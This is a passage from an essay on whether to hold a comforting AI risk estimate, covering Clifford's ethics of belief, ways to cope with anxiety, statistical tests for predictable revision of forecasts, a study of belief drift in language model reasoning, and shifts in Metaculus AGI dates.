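These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If bad decisions did only a quarter as much harm, the best estimate would be 4%. If none of the planner's decisions depended on the estimate, the best estimate would be zero, which means being certain that there will be no catastrophe. A planner determined to reach 10% could adjust the figures until the table gave that result.

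The table also covers only the planner's own days. Somebody who advises a government on AI may sleep better with an estimate of 10%, but other people will bear most of the harm if the advice is bad.

### Holding a belief chosen for comfort

*Evidentialists* think that only evidence can justify a belief. The mathematician W. K. Clifford gave the best-known illustration of this view in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner suspects that his old ship isn't fit to carry emigrants across the ocean. Inspecting and repairing it would be expensive, so he reminds himself of all the voyages it has survived and trusts in Providence. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

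An evidentialist can admit that the planner would be happier at 10%. If somebody offered a million dollars to anyone who believed that Paris was in Spain, people would have an excellent reason to *want* to believe it, and perhaps to visit a hypnotist, but no reason to think it was true. In the same way, a better summer is a reason to want an estimate of 10%, but not a reason to think that 10% is correct.

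Clifford's view seems harsh in some cases. Salow says that if he had a fatal illness, he would rather live out his final days without knowing. Few people would blame a patient for that, especially if there were no treatment to choose and no affairs to settle. Briggs allows that small-town scientists might have practical reasons to believe their hypotheses more strongly than the evidence warrants, since a career may depend on confidence and a discipline may benefit from stubborn members. Briggs treats this as compatible with Qualified Reflection, which can be a real demand on people even if there are others.

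The planner is somewhere between the patient and the shipowner. They can do little about AI, but they vote, save, and talk to people who may take their estimate seriously. If they make themselves believe the risk is 10%, the lower estimate may well be good for them, but they would mislead a friend who wants to know what the evidence supports by passing it on.

The planner may not manage to believe the lower estimate anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" that a person couldn't knowingly acquire a belief at will, regardless of its truth, and still regard it as a belief about how things are. To work out from the table that 16% is the best estimate to have, the planner must compare it with 20%, which they take to be correct. When they finish, they still think the chance of catastrophe is 20%. People in Brunnermeier and Parker's model avoid this problem because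 they don't know that their beliefs are distorted.

Real people can also forget where a belief came from. A planner who lives long enough like someone whose estimate is 10% may stop asking why they hold that estimate. Or they may find arguments for it afterwards and come to think those arguments persuaded them, as Smith worried he had done. Both processes work better the less the planner notices them, and a written plan with a target and a deadline makes them easier to notice.

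### Feeling better at 20%

The planner wanted a lower estimate because they sleep badly and read the news at two in the morning. They may be able to fix that without changing their estimate. In the table, they have two bad days a year for every percentage point of their estimate. If they could halve that rate, they would have 20 fewer bad days a year at 20%, the same relief as believing 10%, and their decisions would be no worse.

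Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends something like this in "Detach the grim-o-meter" (2015). He thinks many people set their mood by the state of the whole world, as if it would be wrong to feel cheerful while terrible things are happening or likely. The world is so large that anyone who does this honestly will always be grim, which doesn't help them improve anything. He suggests letting mood respond to what is happening nearby, where it can be useful, while keeping beliefs about the world as bleak as the evidence requires. Soares almost certainly didn't mean this as a way of playing down the danger from AI, since he later co-wrote a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

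In his essay on predictable updating, Carlsmith similarly treats staying motivated and avoiding depression as a separate skill from estimating the risk. He cautions that making AI doom more vivid isn't always productive.

Reading less is probably the simplest change. If the planner stops following all AI news for the summer, they miss the good news along with the bad, and their expected estimate stays at 20%. Muting only the alarming writers would make their reading one-sided, and they would have to allow for that in their estimate. If they worry about missing something important, they can set aside an hour on the first Sunday of each month to catch up.

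The planner can also stop going over what they already know. *Rumination* is the habit of repeatedly returning to the same distressing thoughts without making progress. Working through an argument a second time may reveal a mistake, but by the fortieth time the planner is unlikely to learn anything new. Some therapists ask anxious patients to postpone their worries to a fixed half-hour each day. A planner who tries this can write down whatever occurs to them at night and examine it the next afternoon. If it is a new argument, they should give it the weight it deserves, even if that raises their estimate.

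Their estimate may also fall gradually as they start sleeping better. They can treat this fall like the one they expected from the holiday, and accept it to the extent that they trust their judgement more when they are rested than when they are tired.

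## Detecting predictable revision in a record of past estimates

If the planner writes down their estimate every week, they will have about thirteen figures by the end of August. Conservation of expected evidence applies to each weekly change, so the planner can check the record for signs that they could have predicted their own revisions.

### Whether one revision predicts the next

Someone who has seen only the first half of a coherent reasoner's log should be unable to predict whether the estimates will, on average, rise or fall in the second half.

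Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this into a test for professional forecasts. He called a forecast efficient if it reflects all the information available at the time. That information includes the forecaster's own past revisions, so in an efficient series the latest revision is uncorrelated with earlier ones. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of them, meaning that revisions tended to follow others in the same direction.

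People produce this pattern when they take in news too slowly. Suppose the planner reads something in the first week of June that justifies a fall from 20% to 12%. A sudden drop feels rash, so they write down 18%, then 16%, 14% and 12% over the following weeks. A friend who knows this habit could predict the last three figures from the first. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found that major forecasters processed news slowly, and that their adjustments looked like those of people who dislike large, rapid changes.

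A run of revisions in one direction can also be bad luck. If many forecasts cover the same few years, one long surprise, such as an oil price that keeps falling when most people expected it to rise, can push them all the same way. Fifty positive results are much weaker evidence of predictable revision if they share a cause.

### How far an estimate should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that uses the size of the revisions. They measure *movement* by squaring each change in a credence and adding up the squares. They measure *uncertainty* by p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. They proved that a coherent reasoner's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty, so on average people should change their minds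 a lot only if they are learning a lot.

The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be the credence now and q the next one. The squared change minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

The planner already knows p, so 1 − 2p is fixed. By conservation of expected evidence, the expected value of q − p is zero, so the expected value of the right-hand side is also zero. The same holds at every later step, and therefore for the record as a whole.

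Before the panel's verdict, the planner's estimate had a 75% chance of falling from 20% to 10% and a 25% chance of rising to 50%. The squared changes are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.03 when weighted by those chances. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and ends at either 0.09 or 0.25, for a weighted average of 0.13. The expected fall in uncertainty is therefore also 0.03, even though bad news would have left the planner more uncertain than before.

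Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could update their forecasts as often as they liked. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors probably can't explain this, because they would have to be implausibly large. The tendency toward excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

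Computers and markets came closer to the rule. A baseball website's algorithm estimated each team's chance of winning after every play, and its estimates moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much.

### A log that swings and a log that slides

Here are two records that the planner might have by September.

| Log | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
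| Twelve swings between 20% and 15%, ending at 20% | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ten falls of one point each, from 20% to 10% | 0.001 | 0.07 |

The swinging planner changed their mind twelve times and ended the summer as uncertain as they began it, which suggests they were reacting to noise or to their mood. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI headlines are weak evidence about the year 2050, so someone who adjusts their estimate after each one may well swing like this.

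Still, a coherent reasoner could produce the same log. The chance of falling from 20% to 15% is at most 80/85, or 94%, and the chance of rising from 15% to 20% is at most 75%. The chance of six of each is therefore at most 12%, which is unusual but not strong evidence of incoherence. If the same thing happened the following summer, the chance of both summers would be at most 1.5%.

Wider swings are harder to excuse. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worked out the ceiling for ten rises from 20% to 30%, each followed by a fall back to 20%. Each rise has at most a 2/3 chance and each fall at most a 7/8 chance, so the ceiling is

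(2/3 × 7/8)<sup>10</sup> = 0.46%

Someone who expects to hold one estimate on Mondays and another by Thursdays for the next few months therefore can't have reached that expectation coherently. They may not know which estimate is better, but they should at least stop treating each swing as new evidence about AI.

In the sliding log, by contrast, the planner became much more confident that there would be no catastrophe, but no single week changed the estimate much. They may have been drifting towards the number they wanted, in which case they could have foreseen the fall in June. Or each week may have carried a risk of bad news that never came. How suspicious the log looks depends on how bad that news could have been.

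| What bad news would have done in any week | Chance of bad news each week | Chance of ten falls in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the estimate by 1 point | 50% | 0.1% |
| Raised the estimate by 9 points | 10% | 35% |
| Raised the estimate to 100% | About 1% | 89% |

The log records only what happened, so it looks the same in all three cases. The planner can make it more useful by also writing down, at the start of each week, what might raise their estimate, how likely that is and how far the estimate would rise. If they can never think of anything that would raise it by more than a point, they have good reason to suspect the slide.

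### Why one log is not enough

Movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average, so the two can differ widely in any single record even if no one made a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for collections of records whose total movement is at least 3. The planner would need a hundred logs like the swinging one to reach that total, or three thousand like the sliding one.

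A single record can occasionally show too much movement to be credible, since a coherent reasoner who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 5. But too little movement in a single record is never enough to rule out coherent reasoning. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election as long as he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. If he starts with a 50% chance and the campaign is long, a perfect reasoner's estimate will rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps whenever he wins, and will make a large movement only when there is a gaffe.

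AI catastrophe resembles the gaffe, and extinction would also leave nobody to contribute a log. If there is no catastrophe, the person who put the risk at 1% a year for 24 years will see their estimate fall from 21.4% to zero, with a total movement of about 0.002 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.17. They will have reasoned perfectly, and logs from other survivors would only repeat the pattern. The planner will learn more by testing their forecasts on questions that could resolve either way and whose outcomes they would survive to check.

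Rounding can distort a small log too. If the planner's real estimate moves between 17% and 18% but they round to the nearest 5%, they will write down 15% and 20%. That multiplies the movement, which is the sum of squared changes, by 25. Augenblick and Rabin found that rounding usually had little effect in their simulations, but it could account for all the swings in the planner's log.

The movement test also isn't the best way to catch someone who wants a particular answer, because it mainly detects a pull towards or away from 50%, as the factor 1 − 2p in the proof suggests. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started at 60% when 50% was right, and whose estimates therefore tended to fall. With 100 records, a simple check of whether the average change was zero caught the problem 52% of the time, and the movement test 6%. For people who overreacted to every piece of evidence, the movement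 test caught the problem 62% of the time, and the simple check 3%. A planner who suspects wishful thinking should therefore start with the simple check and see whether their estimates on frightening questions tend to fall. The movement test is better for a planner who suspects they overreact to evidence.

Good calibration doesn't rule out predictable revision. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who forgets all earlier evidence and bases every estimate on the latest signal. The things this person calls 20% likely may well happen 20% of the time, but their estimates will keep swinging and they will never become more certain.

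### Testing language models

Researchers can collect far more records from language models than from one worried person. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason about what would happen in the world, whether contested opinions were right, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly each stage of the reasoning supported the claim.

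The Martingale Score measures how well a model's current belief predicts the next change in that belief. It is the slope of the best-fit line for these changes plotted against the earlier beliefs, and it should be about zero for a coherent reasoner. A score of 0.1 means that if a model is 10 percentage points more confident in one claim than in another, its next change on the first claim will be 1 point higher on average.

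When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, meaning that the models tended to move further towards whatever they already favoured. The average score per step was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions, and the effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically only lowered the overall average from 0.075 to 0.072. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores was clearly different from zero.

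A positive score shows that a model's earlier and later beliefs are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. A model that starts out too cautious and then reasons well would also get a positive score. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse predictions, which suggests that the reasoning was at least partly at fault. He et al. didn't find this link for conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are erratic.

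The score depends on a judge model's reading of another model's confidence. Random misreadings probably don't explain the result, because they would tend to lower the score. For example, if the judge overstates the first belief, the next change looks smaller than it was. In a small check, two people's ratings also agreed fairly well with the judge's. Newer models have since replaced all six models scored, so the results may not apply to current ones.

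### Dates that keep moving

Many public forecasts about AI are dates rather than probabilities, and the tests don't apply to them directly. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, which roughly means a single system that can do several very different tasks (*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, 2020). In July 2025, the median answer was 2 May 2027. By 2026, it had moved four months later, to 3 September 2027. It might seem that the forecasters should have predicted this and chosen a later date in 2025.

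A coherent person can expect their median date, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely, to move. Suppose someone gives a two-thirds chance to 2028 and a one-third chance to 2050, and will find out tomorrow which is right. Their median today is 2028. Tomorrow it will be 2028 with probability two-thirds and 2050 with probability one-third, for an average of about 2035, seven years later than today's median. Their mean date is about 2035 today, and its expected value tomorrow is the same.

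A median can also move later just because the event hasn't happened. If there is a 30% chance of an announcement in each year that begins without one, the median at the start of each such year falls in the following year. A forecaster will say 2027 at the start of 2026, and if 2026 passes without an announcement, they will say 2028. They can be 70% sure in advance that their date will move later.

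Mean dates obey conservation of expected evidence, but they are hard to use. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.5% chance to a date after 2200, which makes the mean more than two years later than if that chance belonged to 2027. One also cannot tell from the means alone whether they are moving too much. Augenblick and Rabin showed that any series of mean forecasts, however wild, could be very likely for a coherent person who thinks extreme outcomes are possible. To judge the movement, one also has to know how widely the person's possible dates are spread.

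The probability that something will happen by a fixed date is easier to test. In July 2025, the forecasters gave a 75% chance of a weakly general system by 9 May 2030. Later, when their median stood at 3 September 2027, they gave a 75% chance of one by 1 November 2029. They had therefore become less confident of an announcement by May 2027 but more confident of one by the end of 2029. Tracking only the median, which moved later, would miss the second change.

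These figures also come from a crowd whose members change. Metaculus counted 1,663 forecasters on the question in July 2025 and about 1,800 in 2026, so the group's forecast can move even if no individual changes their mind. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, Metaculus leaves the ruling to a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Forecasters may therefore change their dates because they now expect those three to vote differently, without learning anything new about when AI will improve.
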